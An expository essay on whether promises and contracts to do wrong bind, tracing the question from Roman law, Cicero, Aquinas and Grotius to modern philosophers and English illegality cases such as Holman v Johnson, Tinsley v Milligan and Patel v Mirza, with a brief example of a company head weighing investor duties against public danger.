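# Why promises and contracts to commit wrongs do not bind

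## What it is for a promise to bind

A promise is an undertaking by which one person comes to owe another some act or abstention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) points out that promissory duties are unusual in two respects. We owe everyone a duty not to harm them, whether or not we agreed to it, whereas a promisor owes her duty to a particular person and creates it herself. From Roman law onward, many jurists and moralists have held that this freedom to create duties has a limit, and that nobody can acquire a duty to do wrong by promising to do it. Courts generally refuse to uphold contracts to commit crimes. Some philosophers disagree and think a promise to do wrong can bind, even where the promisor ought to break it. The disagreement matters in business because some theories base a manager's duty to shareholders on a promise, and the head of a company (an AI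 company, for instance) may find that the most profitable course endangers people who had no part in that promise.

### Promisor, promisee and third party

A promisor makes a promise to a promisee. Open Casebook's *Introduction*, an online text on contract law, gives the definition from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law. Under that definition, a promise is an expression of intention that justifies the promisee in understanding that the promisor has made a commitment, so a forecast of what one will probably do is not a promise.

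Most writers think that a promise needs the promisee's acceptance. The philosopher Stephen Darwall compares a promise to a gift, which the intended recipient can always turn down. Once a promise has been accepted, the promisee can also release the promisor from it. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), believed thoughtful people agreed that the promisee can annul the obligation, and he saw a difficulty where the promisee has died and can no longer do so.

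A third party is someone whom the promise affects but who neither made nor accepted it. If Ann promises Ben to cut down Carla's tree, Ben can release Ann from the promise, but not from her duty to leave Carla's property alone. Carla could permit Ann to cut down the tree, but she cannot release Ann from the promise to Ben.

A contract is a promise, or a set of promises, that the law will enforce. Under the common law it requires an offer, an acceptance and consideration, which is something each side gives or promises in exchange. *Philosophy of Contract Law* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) gives the example of Brody, who accepts Susan's offer to sell him a canoe for a set price. The two then have a contract. If Susan had instead promised him the canoe as a birthday present, she would owe it to him morally, but he could not normally sue for it.

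Law and morality also differ over what follows a breach. Courts usually award money rather than compel performance. A seller who delivers her goods to a later, higher bidder must compensate the first buyer for his loss, but she may keep any extra profit from the breach, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* (2015). Seana Shiffrin adds in *The Divergence of Contract and Promise* (2007) that the promisee is legally expected to look for another supplier, though morally that burden should fall on the promisor. She also notes that courts generally refuse to punish even a deliberate breach. So what a court will do about a promise is weak evidence of what the promisor owes.

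### Four claims about a promise to do wrong

In *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, David Owens (2016) offers three marks for telling whether an obligation exists. First, it makes sense to do a thing simply because one is obliged to, even if one can see nothing else in its favour. Second, the obligation excludes certain considerations from one's deliberation. Someone who has promised to go on holiday with a friend does not weigh that trip against a more attractive invitation that comes later, although a bad injury would still count. Third, breach ordinarily makes guilt and blame appropriate, so there is something to forgive.

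None of these marks implies that the promisor ought, on the whole, to do what she promised. Owens follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued in 1955 that one can say without contradiction "I have an obligation to him" and "I ought not to do it". Not everyone uses "obligation" this way. But if Hart is right about ordinary speech, the statement that an immoral promise "does not bind" may mean any of the following.

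1. The promise is void: it creates no obligation from the start.
2. The promise creates an obligation, but a stronger consideration overrides it, and the promisor ought not to fulfil it.
3. The promisor is right to break the promise, and yet the breach wrongs the promisee.
4. The agreement is unenforceable: a court will not uphold it, whatever the parties owe each other morally.

Military orders illustrate the difference between "void" and "overridden". If an officer orders a soldier to marry a particular person, Owens says, the order is outside the officer's authority and the soldier has no duty to obey it. But soldiers may be justified, all things considered, in disobeying a foolish order to attack and still have had an obligation to obey it.

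Suppose Sam promises two friends that he will drive the getaway car when they rob a bank, but on the morning of the robbery he changes his mind and stays home. Almost everyone would agree that he was right to stay home and that he should never have promised. In *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, Liberman uses a promise of this kind to distinguish whether a promise is wrong to make from whether it counts as a promise at all. Liberman holds that it does count but is wrong to make, partly because people tend to keep their word, so promising makes the crime more likely. The four claims have different implications for Sam's moral relationship with his friends after he stays home.

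Suppose Sam's promise to drive the getaway car was void. Then he owes the robbers nothing because of it, they have no broken promise to complain of, and he never needed them to release him. He might still be at fault on other grounds. If he gave no warning and they ran out of the bank to find armed police and no car, that would count against him because it left them in danger. Shiffrin, who thinks such promises are invalid, holds that Sam also did wrong in making the promise, because he presented himself as taking on an obligation that nobody could take on. He would have done that wrong even if he had turned up and driven.

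Suppose instead that the promise created an obligation and the duty not to rob overrode it. Sam still ought not to rob, but the promise now has some weight, which could tip the balance in other cases. In Owens's example, one ought not to shove people aside on the way to the bus stop, but a sufficiently serious promise might justify doing so. On this reading, it matters how grave the wrong is. What Sam owes afterwards remains open. One could hold that an obligation matters only as a weight in deciding what to do, so Sam may stay at home without remorse if he has weighed everything correctly. Or one could hold that he still owes something because of the defeated obligation.

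Owens takes the latter view and adds that breach wrongs the promisee. If Owens is right, Sam's friends should not blame him, since he had a justification, but he has still let them down. Some guilt is appropriate, and he might well ask their forgiveness as well as explain himself. Owens supports the general point with another case. Someone has promised her limited stock of a lifesaving drug to one group of patients, and then learns that it would save more people in another group. Even if she rightly sends it to the larger group, she will feel something towards the first that she would not have felt without the promise, and that feeling calls for forgiveness, not just understanding. The example is persuasive, but the patients asked for nothing wrong and Sam's friends did, so a reader can accept what Owens says about the drug and still doubt that bank robbers have anything to forgive.

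A residual duty is what a promisor still owes after rightly refusing to perform, and it can require more than words. Stefan Riedener and Philipp Schwind observe in *The Point of Promises* that a broken promise sometimes calls only for apology and repair, and sometimes for the next best thing as well. A father who has promised his children to give up tobacco, and who smokes at a party, must not only apologize but also not smoke from then on. If Sam's friends had paid him in advance, returning the money would be an obvious candidate for a residual duty, although someone who thinks the promise was void could also require him to return it, on the ground that he has no title to keep it.

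The last claim, that the agreement is unenforceable, means that Sam's friends could not sue him for the takings they lost, and that Sam, had he driven, could not have sued them for his share. Judicial decisions support this claim directly. Because it is consistent with each of the other three claims, those decisions bear on whether the promise was morally void only with a further argument about why judges refuse to enforce such agreements.

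### Why promises bind at all

How far promises reach depends partly on where their force comes from, and there are three main accounts of that.

One account treats promising as a power to create obligations by declaring them. Hart described the promisee as acquiring temporary authority over the promisor's will in some specific matter. Those who accept this account disagree about the basis of the power. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz appeals to the value of being able to commit oneself to others and so cooperate with them, while Owens appeals to people's interest in having such authority for its own sake. Shiffrin argues that people need the power to conduct close relationships on terms of equal respect. An older version, the natural right theory, derives the power from each person's right to decide how she will act, and limits it to matters she was already free to decide. The Dutch jurist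 Hugo Grotius used this reasoning in 1625 to argue that a promise to do something in itself unlawful binds nobody.

David Hume thought that a power to create duties by an act of will was as mysterious as transubstantiation. On the account that descends from him, promising is a social practice that people invented so that they could rely on one another. John Rawls compared a promise to a home run, which exists only within the rules of baseball, and argued that someone who uses a just practice of promising and then breaks her word takes its benefits without doing her part. T. M. Scanlon objected that a broken promise mainly wrongs the promisee, not the practice. The practice account does not by itself settle whether immoral promises bind. That depends on which rules would serve people best, and the best rules could conceivably recognise some obligations that one ought not to fulfil.

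Scanlon's account starts from expectations. Roughly, if one person deliberately assures another, who wants the assurance, that she will do something, she must do it unless the other consents to her not doing it or there is some special justification. Judith Jarvis Thomson similarly understood a promise as an invitation to rely on the promisor. Such accounts naturally emphasize warning people in time and compensating them for their losses. Critics point to the friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes him any more. He raises no expectations, yet he seems to owe what he promised. Critics also argue that the account is circular, since the promisee's best reason for expecting performance is usually that the promisor is already obligated to perform.

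### Agents, fiduciaries and a promise to investors

People who run companies act on behalf of others. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, shall act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the agent consents. The agent then owes the principal a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty and care towards someone whose affairs one manages. People other than agents also owe fiduciary duties, including parents to their children and court-appointed lawyers to their clients.

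Fiduciary relationships are also more demanding than contracts. A party to an ordinary contract must carry out its terms in good faith but may otherwise look after her own interests. A fiduciary must keep serving the other person's interests as circumstances change, including in ways neither of them foresaw, and the law, rather than the parties' original intentions, determines what loyalty requires.

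Suppose the head of a company raises money by promising investors that she will seek the highest return on it. They accept the promise and pay. Some years later, the company's most profitable option is to release a product, such as a powerful AI system, that would put the public in grave danger. She knows about the danger, and the investors may or may not.

Her promise is harder to classify than Sam's. Sam's friends knew they were recruiting him for a robbery, whereas seeking a return on investment is a respectable thing to promise, and perhaps nobody foresaw this situation. She would also be imposing a risk, which may be larger or smaller, so it matters whether her promise is void in such circumstances or has some weight that a great enough danger overrides. The promise may never have covered these circumstances. Riedener and Schwind quote the philosopher W. D. Ross, who remarked that people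 seldom state all the conditions their promises carry because conversation would be tedious if they did. It is also unclear whether her duty to the investors comes from a promise, since company law may impose duties on her that she never explicitly undertook.

The public agreed to nothing, and the investors cannot waive the public's claims. If she refuses to release the product, she may owe the investors nothing, an explanation, an apology, or some of their money back.

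## Roman law, Aquinas and Grotius on promises to do wrong

### The weapon left by a friend who goes mad

One of the oldest examples concerns a debt rather than a promise. In Book I of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates examines the idea that justice consists in telling the truth and paying what one owes. Suppose a friend leaves his weapons with you while sane and asks for them back after going mad. Socrates says nobody would think you right to return them, so the definition fails. But he does not conclude that the madman has lost his claim, and his companion Polemarchus soon agrees that the weapons are still, in a sense, due to their owner.

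Cicero took up the case three centuries later in *De Officiis* (44 BC), his treatise on duties, and set it beside cases of promising. He thought that duties of justice rest on two principles, harming nobody and protecting the common interest, and that what these principles require can change with circumstances. An advocate who has agreed to appear in court may stay at home if his son falls dangerously ill. If a man deposits money with you and then proposes to make war on your country, you should not give it back. In legend, Agamemnon vowed to sacrifice to the goddess Diana the most beautiful creature born that year in his kingdom, which turned out to be his daughter Iphigenia. Cicero thinks he should have broken the vow.

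It is unclear whether Cicero considered such promises void or overridden. He calls some of them not binding, but of others he says only that one should not keep them, and in the advocate's case he weighs a greater good against a lesser one. He is clearer that a promisor who breaks his word must give up what he was offered for it. In his example, a rich man will leave a wise man his fortune only if the wise man promises to dance in the forum in broad daylight, and the wise man agrees. Cicero says that if the wise man believes such dancing is wrong, he should break his promise and refuse the inheritance. He adds that the dance would not be wrong if the wise man gave the fortune to the state in a grave crisis, so for him the wrongness of an act can depend on what is at stake.

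Hardship for the promisor does not always release him. The Carthaginians captured the Roman general Regulus and sent him to Rome on parole to negotiate an exchange of prisoners. He advised the Senate against the exchange, then went back to Carthage and died under torture. Cicero admires him for it, arguing that moral wrong is a worse evil than pain. Yet Cicero also says that one may break a promise that would harm the promisor more than it would benefit the promisee. The two positions may be hard to reconcile, but keeping this oath hurt mainly Regulus himself, whereas Agamemnon sacrificed his daughter to keep his vow.

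### Shameful stipulations and shameful commissions

Roman lawyers turned some of Cicero's exceptions to the duty to keep promises into rules about which agreements a court would recognise. Their basic formal contract was the stipulation, in which one party asked "Do you promise?", the other answered, and the spoken words created the obligation. Justinian's *The Digest or Pandects*, a sixth-century collection of extracts from earlier jurists that S. P. Scott translated into English in 1932, includes two short passages on stipulations to do wrong. Ulpian writes that dishonourable stipulations generally have no force. Pomponius gives the examples of promises to commit homicide or sacrilege, and adds that the praetor, the magistrate who controlled access to the courts, must refuse an action on any such obligation.

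Ulpian seems to say that the promise is void, and Pomponius that it is unenforceable. If the stipulation had no force, it is unclear why the praetor needed to refuse anything. Perhaps the formal words created an apparent claim that the magistrate had to block. The passages cannot settle the question, since the compilers of the *Digest* joined extracts from two different books. Neither jurist gives a reason for the rule.

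Another jurist, Paulus, comes closer to giving a reason. He says that no obligation arises if someone stipulates for an act that nature does not permit, or one that the law permanently forbids, as it forbids a man to marry his sister. By treating these cases together, Paulus suggests that the promisor lacks the power to do either act. But he also applies the rule to marrying an adopted sister, even though that prohibition may end, because the agreement immediately offends against good morals. This is a different reason, since it places the fault in making the agreement.

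In the Roman contract of mandate, one person undertook without pay to carry out a commission for another. The person who gave the commission could sue if the agent neglected it, and the agent could recover his expenses. In Book 17 of the *Digest*, Ulpian holds that a commission to do something shameful creates no mandate, so neither party can sue on it. *The Institutes of Justinian*, a textbook for law students, gives the example of Titius, who commissions you to steal, damage property or injure someone. If you pay a penalty for doing it, you cannot sue him to recover the money.

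This rule applies in both directions. If you refuse to steal for Titius, he cannot sue you on the mandate. If you obey, you must bear any loss yourself and cannot treat the theft as his affair. An English court later likewise refused to help a highwayman who sued his partner for a share of their takings. The rule does not settle the more common case, in which an agent agrees to look after someone's business and later receives an order they should not carry out.

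### Aquinas on wicked oaths

The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas discussed promises to do wrong when writing about oaths in *The Summa Theologica* (translated by English Dominicans, 1947 edition). An oath, he explains, calls on God as a witness. Someone who swears to do a thing must make his words come true. But a good oath needs judgment and justice as well as truth. One must swear with discretion, and what one swears to do must be lawful. An oath to commit a sin lacks justice, so nobody should keep it.

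Aquinas separates the wrong of swearing an oath from the wrong of keeping it. A man who swears to commit adultery sins in swearing, and would sin again by keeping the oath. A man who swears never to enter a religious order also sins in swearing, because he obstructs a greater good. He would not sin by keeping that oath, though he would do better to break it.

In the Gospel of Mark, Herod swears to give a girl who has danced for him whatever she asks, and she asks for the head of John the Baptist. Aquinas thinks the oath could have been lawful when Herod swore it, if it carried the implied condition that she ask for something it was right to grant, but that killing John was still wrong. He judges Jephthah, a leader of Israel in the Book of Judges, more harshly. Jephthah vowed that if God gave him victory, he would sacrifice whatever first came out of his house to meet him, and his daughter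 came out. In *Question 88. Vows*, the part of the *Summa* on promises to God, Aquinas repeats a verdict he attributes to Jerome, that Jephthah was foolish to make the vow and wicked to keep it. The vow was foolish from the start because it did not rule out a creature he could not lawfully sacrifice.

Aquinas argues in *Of Perjury*, a later question of the *Summa*, that a man who swears to commit murder is guilty of perjury as soon as he swears, because what he swears to do is unlawful. He commits no further perjury by failing to kill, since murder was never a proper subject for an oath. This answers the objection that he cannot avoid sinning because he must become either a murderer or a perjurer. On this view, and contrary to Owens, Sam should repent of his promise to the robbers but not of breaking it.

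Aquinas argues that a vow cannot be a promise to sin. A promise, he says, is an undertaking to do something for someone, whereas saying that one will do something against someone is a threat. Every sin is against God, so nobody can promise God a sin. The argument works because the recipient of the vow is also the one the act offends. It does not cover Sam's promise to his friends, because they want the robbery and its victims are the bank and its customers. For promises between people, Aquinas has to rely on the requirement of justice, which makes the oath a bad one but does not quite explain why the person who received it gets no claim.

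Aquinas says more about claims when he discusses force. If a robber makes a traveller swear to pay him, the traveller owes the robber nothing, because someone who uses force deserves to have the promise broken. The traveller still owes it to God to do what he swore in God's name, although he may go to court afterwards to recover the money. This duty to God covers only lawful acts, so if he had sworn to commit a sin, nothing would bind him to do it.

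*Of Perjury* also addresses promises of obedience, such as an agent's. Suppose a man swears to do whatever another person wills, and the other orders something intolerable. Aquinas replies that such a promise carries an understood condition that the commands be lawful and virtuous, and not unbearable or immoderate. The promise is sound but does not include the wrongful order, so an agent who refuses that order breaks no promise and must still do the rest of what she agreed to do.

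### Grotius's argument from lack of power

Unlike the jurists, Grotius argued from what a promise is. In *On Promises*, part of *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625), he replied to the French jurist Connanus, who thought that breaking a bare promise was fickle but not unjust. An owner can transfer his property by giving a sufficient sign that he wants to. Grotius saw no reason why people, who have the same power over their actions as over their property, could not transfer a claim on their actions in the same way.

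Grotius distinguished three ways of speaking about the future. Someone may sincerely state an intention and later change his mind without blame. Someone may also give a firm assurance that creates a duty, like a duty of gratitude, but gives the other person no right to demand performance. In a full or "perfect" promise, the promisor shows that he means to give the other person that right. If he promises to give something, he begins to part with his property, and if he promises to do something, he parts with a portion of his liberty.

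The argument about wrongs follows from this account, and one can set it out in four steps.

1. A full promise transfers to the promisee a right over some action of the promisor's.
2. The promise takes all its force from the promisor's own right over that action, and extends no further than that right.
3. Nobody has, or ever could have, a right to do what is in itself unlawful.
4. Therefore a promise to do such a thing transfers nothing, and creates no obligation.

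If the argument succeeds, the promise is void in the strict sense. Sam's friends may have a complaint against him, but they have no right to what he promised, just as people who buy a house from a man who does not own it do not become its owners.

The third step can look more or less obvious depending on the translation. In one, Grotius says that nobody has a "right" to do unlawful things, while the older English translation that Owens quotes has "power". Sam has the power to rob a bank in the ordinary sense, since he can drive and knows where the bank is, but he lacks the moral standing to do it. The argument depends on the moral sense, so the rule that nobody has to do the impossible does not support it.

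Much therefore depends on the second step, and on what sort of freedom a promisor must have before he can give it up. Before he promised, Sam had no duty to his friends either to commit the robbery or to refrain from it, and one could say that this is the freedom he surrendered to them. Grotius has to hold that Sam had nothing to surrender, because he already had a duty to the bank's customers. The comparison with property makes this plausible, because a seller cannot pass on goods free of a third party's title. But someone who believes that obligations can conflict would dispute that creating a duty to one person requires having no contrary duty to anyone else. Owens disputes it, and Shiffrin defends a version of Grotius's view.

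The argument also covers fewer cases than the Roman rule. Suppose a man promises a reward to anyone who will kill his rival. He has every right to hand over money, so on the four steps alone he could bind himself to pay. Grotius therefore gives a further reason, that the promise is wicked because it encourages the crime.

### Hobbes and Locke

If a duty to a third party leaves a promisor with no right to transfer, a duty created by an earlier promise should do the same. Thomas Hobbes accepted this in *Leviathan* (1651), writing that "a former covenant makes void a later" because a man who has passed his right to one person today no longer has it to pass to another tomorrow. On Owens's reading, Hobbes thought no act is wrong in itself, since all obligations begin with a covenant. A promise to rob would then be void only because of some previous agreement, such as a covenant to obey a sovereign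 whose laws forbid robbery.

The rule about earlier and later promises gives odd results in ordinary life. Owens imagines someone who promises to have lunch with a friend and then promises to help John move house at the same time. John cannot move without help, so the promisor probably ought to help him, even though the lunch was promised first. Hobbes could reply that the later promise cancels the earlier one here, so that still only one binds. But then the promisor would have no broken promise to apologise for, whereas most people would think he owed the friend an explanation and perhaps another lunch. Owens infers that both promises bind and one of them must give way.

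Grotius may have avoided this difficulty by speaking of what is unlawful "in itself". Owens suggests that under this wording nobody can promise to share a cannibal feast, but a person can still make two lunch appointments for the same day and owe something to both friends. That fits common opinion better than Hobbes's rule does. But Grotius's appeal to lack of power cannot explain why a duty not to rob removes Sam's right to promise a robbery, while a duty to one friend does not remove his right to promise lunch to another.

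In the *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), John Locke applied the idea to power over people. He argued that nobody can give more power than he has. Since a man has no right to take his own life, he cannot by agreement give someone else absolute power over it. Locke also argued that the members of a society cannot give their legislature arbitrary power over lives and possessions, because none of them had such power.

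This second use of the idea completes what the Roman jurists said about commissions. On Grotius's argument, you could not give Titius, your principal, a right to your committing theft, and on Locke's, Titius could not give you a right to steal because he had none himself. If both arguments are sound, neither an agent's promise nor her principal's instructions justify the wrong.

### When the wrong appears only later

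Sam's promise was bad from the beginning, but a promise to return a sword is not, and Herod's may not have been. The company head's promise to her investors is more like Herod's than Sam's, so it matters how far Grotius's argument extends to such cases.

Grotius's argument, as he states it, does not cover promises that become wrong to keep only after they are made, such as a promise to return a sword to an owner who has since gone mad. The argument excludes acts that nobody could ever have a right to do, and returning a sword to its owner is usually proper. Grotius does discuss the opposite change, in which something not yet in the promisor's power may later come within it. The obligation is then suspended, and a promisor who can bring the condition about must try to do so.

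Describing the act more fully would extend the argument too far, because almost any act that turns out badly is wrong under a full enough description. If handing a sword to a madman is always wrong, the keeper never had a right to do it and his promise never included it. By the same reasoning, having lunch while John is stranded with his furniture would be wrong in itself, so the promise of lunch would be void for that occasion and the friend would have nothing to forgive, and the distinction that separated Grotius from Hobbes would disappear.

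Grotius's remarks on mistakes offer a better explanation. He takes from Cicero the case of a father who believes his son is dead and promises his estate to a nephew. When the son turns out to be alive, the father is free, because he made the promise only on the supposition that his son was dead. If he was careless, he must compensate the nephew for any damage, but Grotius bases that duty on the injury, not the promise. Likewise, someone who agrees to look after a sword presumably assumes that the owner will be sane when he asks for it back, and Aquinas read a similar condition into Herod's oath.

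This works as long as the parties left the condition unspoken because it was too obvious to mention. But if the owner foresees his illness and says, "Return it whenever I ask, whatever state I am in," and the keeper agrees, there is no unspoken condition to appeal to. It would still be wrong to hand a violent madman his sword.

Aquinas's account also covers promises that become wrongful only after they are made. In explaining how the Church can dispense people from their oaths, he says that something good in general may become evil in a particular emergency, and then it comes under neither law nor vow. A dispensation means that the oath no longer covers something it once did, not that a person may break the oath. This is possible because the subject of an oath about the future can change. The obligation lasts only until the act becomes unlawful, whatever the parties said or intended.

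On any of these accounts, we must know that the act has become wrong before we can say that the promise no longer requires it. This is easy to know when the owner of the sword is raving. If he is merely drunk, or has quarrelled with his neighbour that morning, the keeper has to judge how dangerous it would be to return the sword, and neither Grotius nor Aquinas explains whether the keeper's promise should count for anything in that judgment. Cicero's way of weighing goods and harms allows it to count, but then a sufficiently important promise might justify taking some risk with other people's safety.

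The accounts also differ over what the keeper owes once he has rightly refused to return the sword. He should look after it and return it if the owner recovers, but that proves little about promises, since the sword still belongs to the owner. Aquinas's remarks on vows that become impossible to fulfil are more helpful. A man who has vowed to enter a monastery that will not admit him must do what he can, and if his main purpose was to become a monk, he must try another house. Aquinas was writing about impossibility, not wrongdoing, but the same reasoning fits Herod, who could have refused the girl John's head and still offered her anything else it was right to give.

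## Illegal contracts in the courts, from 1725 to 2026

When someone sues on an agreement to do wrong, judges have usually asked whether a court should help that person. This question is narrower than the one Grotius asked, because judges can answer it without deciding whether the promise created an obligation. Lawyers call the rules under which judges refuse such help the illegality doctrine. English judges developed it through individual cases rather than from a code, and they have changed their minds about its purpose more than once.

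### Highwaymen, smuggled tea and a carriage

In October 1725 John Everet sued Joseph Williams in the Court of Exchequer in London. Both men were highwaymen, and Everet thought Williams had kept more than his share of the takings. His lawyers presented the two as business partners who had done well on Hounslow Heath, where they "dealt with a gentleman for a gold watch", and who had acquired other goods worth more than £200 very cheaply. Everet asked the court to calculate the profits and make Williams pay him what he was owed. The court dismissed the claim as scandalous and impertinent, and fined Everet's two solicitors £50 each.

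No report from the time survives, so the case is better evidence of what the court did than of why. The judges seem to have taken the claim as an insult, although the authorities of the 1720s depended on robbers to give evidence against their old gangs, as Rawlings explains in *The Highwayman's Case* (2022). Everet himself was at various times an informer, a thieftaker and a gaoler before he returned to robbery and was hanged. In the leading modern decision, the UK Supreme Court's *Patel (Respondent) v Mirza (Appellant)* (2016), Lord Sumption, one of the judges, thought that the wish to avoid being tainted by litigants' crimes had long ceased to be a respectable basis for the doctrine, since judges have to look into those crimes for many purposes.

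Lord Mansfield, the Chief Justice, gave a better reason in Holman v Johnson (1775). The plaintiff had sold tea at Dunkirk to a buyer he knew meant to smuggle it into England. The buyer did not pay and, when sued, argued that the sale was illegal. Mansfield said, in words lawyers have quoted ever since, that "no court will lend its aid" to someone whose claim rests on an immoral or illegal act. But the seller won, because he had taken no part in the smuggling and knowing about it did not bar his claim.

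Mansfield acknowledged that the rule can help defendants. He thought the objection that a contract is illegal sounded bad coming from a party to it, and said that helping that party is not why courts allow it. If the two sides changed places, the other one would benefit. Where both are equally at fault, whoever holds the money keeps it.

A court's refusal to enforce an illegal contract therefore does not mean that the defendant was in the right. The court turned Everet away because of a policy about what courts should assist, not because it had decided that Williams deserved the larger share or had kept his word. Williams benefited although he was equally guilty. Because the policy protects the public and not the parties, a judge must raise illegality even if neither side mentions it, as the trial judge did in Patel v Mirza.

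In Pearce v Brooks (1866), a coachbuilder sued a prostitute for the hire of an ornamental brougham, a light closed carriage. He lost under the rule because the jury found that she wanted it for her trade and that he knew this. It is hard to distinguish this case from Holman v Johnson by knowledge, since both suppliers knew what their customers intended. Lord Toulson, who wrote the main judgment in Patel, thought the difference had something to do with the type of goods. Lord Denning had suggested in 1963 that active participation bars a claim and mere knowledge does not. But the Law Commission, the official body that proposes reforms of English law, found no clear guidance in the cases on what counts as participating.

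Judges had similar trouble where someone performed a lawful contract in an unlawful way. In the St John Shipping case (1957), a ship's master overloaded his vessel and was fined £1,200. The extra cargo added £2,295 to the shipowners' charges for the voyage. It arrived safely, but the cargo owners refused to pay that amount. Mr Justice Devlin made them pay. If the overloading had made the whole contract illegal, he reasoned, the shipowners would have lost all their charges for the voyage, a much heavier penalty than Parliament had laid down.

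In Ashmore, Benson, Pease v Dawson (1973), hauliers overloaded a lorry, which toppled because the driver was careless. The manufacturers who owned the load could not recover the cost of repairing it, because their transport manager had been present at the loading and knew about the excess weight. The manufacturers had not obviously behaved worse than the shipowners.

Courts have always made exceptions to this refusal for people who are less responsible for the illegality than the other party. In 1899 a court allowed a claim by a man who had illegally enlisted in a private army for the Jameson Raid, an armed incursion into the Transvaal, because his recruiter had falsely told him that the Crown approved of it. In 1960 a tenant recovered an illegal premium he had paid to his landlord, because the law against such premiums existed to protect tenants. Sam could not use either exception, because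 nobody deceived him about the robbery and the law against robbery does not exist to protect people who help commit it.

### A house in one woman's name

The next landmark case was decided on a procedural point. Miss Tinsley and Miss Milligan bought a house together and put it in Tinsley's name alone, so that Milligan could claim social security benefits by pretending not to own her home. Milligan made false claims for years, and Tinsley knowingly went along with it. Milligan eventually confessed to the social security department and reached a settlement with it, but the two women fell out. Tinsley, the sole owner on paper, tried to evict Milligan, who asked the court to declare that she owned half the house.

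In Tinsley v Milligan (1993) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found for Milligan by three votes to two. All five judges rejected the Court of Appeal's test, which was whether helping her would affront the public conscience. The majority asked whether she had to rely on the illegality to make out her claim, which became known as the reliance test. English law presumed that someone who paid part of the price of a house kept a share in it, so Milligan had only to show that she had paid and that the two women regarded themselves as joint owners. She did not have to explain why the house was in Tinsley's name, so the fraud did not bar her claim.

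Most lawyers liked the result more than the reasoning. When a parent put property in a child's name, the law presumed the opposite, that the transfer was a gift. If Tinsley had been Milligan's daughter, Milligan would have had to rebut that presumption by revealing the fraud, and would have lost. Something like this happened in Collier v Collier (2002). A father had leased property to his daughter to hold for him, so as to deceive his creditors, and could not get it back, though his scheme was no more dishonest than Milligan's. Lord Justice Mance, one of the judges who decided against him, disliked the outcome and called the distinction little more than cosmetic.

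Lord Goff, who dissented in Tinsley, would have refused Milligan's claim. He regretted the hardship this would cause but thought reform should come from Parliament after a full inquiry. The Law Commission held such an inquiry and found that the law was complicated, uncertain and arbitrary, and that judges mostly reached fair results by straining the rules without saying why. In 2012 the government declined to take up the commission's only bill on the subject, which concerned trusts. The Supreme Court then heard three illegality cases in 2014 and 2015 but could not agree on a method, and its president, Lord Neuberger, called for a larger panel to settle the matter.

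### Money paid for a bet that nobody placed

Nine judges heard Patel v Mirza. Mr Patel had paid Mr Mirza £620,000 to bet on the share price of the bank RBS. Mirza expected his contacts there to tell him in advance about a government announcement that would move the price. The information never came, so Mirza placed no bets, but he kept the money despite promising to repay it. The agreement was a conspiracy to commit insider dealing, a crime under the Criminal Justice Act 1993.

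Patel could not have sued Mirza for failing to place the bets. Lord Sumption explained that a court would have refused to order performance or award damages, because Patel would have had to rely on an agreement that required a crime. If Mirza had placed the bets with the spread-betting firm IG Index, that separate contract would have been enforceable, because the Criminal Justice Act 1993 protects ordinary dealings in securities.

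But Patel did get his £620,000 back, and all nine judges agreed that he should. He claimed in unjust enrichment, the branch of law under which someone must return a benefit that he has no good ground for keeping. Patel had paid for bets that never took place. Returning the money put both men back where they would have been without the agreement. It did not carry out the crime or give Patel any profit from it.

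A void agreement creates no duty to perform, but a party may still have to return money received under it. Mirza had no duty to place the insider bet, but he had to return Patel's £620,000 because no effective contract entitled him to keep it. So if a court made Sam return an advance from the robbers, that would not be evidence that his promise ever bound him.

Mansfield had reached similar results in the eighteenth century. In Walker v Chapman (1773) a page to the King took a £50 bribe to secure a man a place in the Customs, failed to do so, and had to repay it. Mansfield had given his reason in an earlier case: "no man will venture to take, if he knows he is liable to refund." Later judges were stricter. In 1925 a man who had given money to a charity in return for a promised knighthood that he never received could not recover it. Judges of that period tended to allow recovery only if the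 payer had repented and withdrawn in time.

The trial judge in Patel dismissed the claim partly because Patel had not withdrawn from the scheme, which had failed on its own. The UK Supreme Court dropped the requirement to withdraw. Lord Neuberger and Lord Sumption thought it moralistic, and quoted an earlier judge's remark that justice is not a reward for merit.

The judges were less united on whether someone who pays for a serious crime can recover the money. In 1801 a judge had suggested that some bargains, such as hiring a murderer, might be too immoral for a court to discuss. Lord Toulson left the point open. Lord Neuberger thought that someone who pays for a murder or a robbery should normally be able to recover the payment, whether or not the crime took place, because a criminal who succeeds should not be better off than one who fails. Lord Sumption agreed, writing that if he paid a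 hitman £10,000 to kill an enemy, the hitman should neither kill the enemy nor have the £10,000.

Neither party is a deserving owner of such money. Lord Sumption mentions that Aquinas would have given it to charity. Courts cannot order this, but the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 allows the state to confiscate the money, which has a similar effect.

It can also be hard to decide how much money to return. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, raises the hypothetical case in which Mirza had traded illegally and lost £100,000 of the money. Someone who has spent money in good faith before having to repay it can ordinarily plead that his position has changed, but there is authority that a defendant cannot base this plea on illegal dealings. If a court tried to divide the loss between the two men, it would be settling accounts between partners in crime, which the court refused to do for Everet.

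### The split over method in Patel v Mirza

The nine judges disagreed about how to decide such cases in future. Lord Toulson wrote for five of them, and Lord Neuberger endorsed his approach in a separate judgment, so that Lim (2017), in *Ex Turpi Causa*, counts the division as six to three. The majority abandoned the reliance test. Their starting point was that a court should refuse a claim only if allowing it would damage the integrity of the legal system, which they understood, following the Canadian judge Beverley McLachlin, mainly as a matter of consistency. A legal system contradicts itself if its civil courts reward what its criminal courts punish. To find out whether a claim would have that effect, a judge should consider:

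1. the purpose of the prohibition that the claimant broke, and whether refusing the claim would serve it;
2. any other public policy that refusing the claim would undermine;
3. whether refusing the claim would be out of proportion to the wrong, given that punishing people is the job of the criminal courts.

Lord Toulson suggested judging proportionality by how serious the conduct was, how central it was to the contract, whether it was intentional, and whether one party was much more to blame than the other, though he did not want to give a complete list. Insider dealing law exists to stop people exploiting secret information in the market, and nobody had exploited any in Patel's case. Letting Mirza keep the money would not have protected the market, and Patel's loss would have been out of proportion to what he had done.

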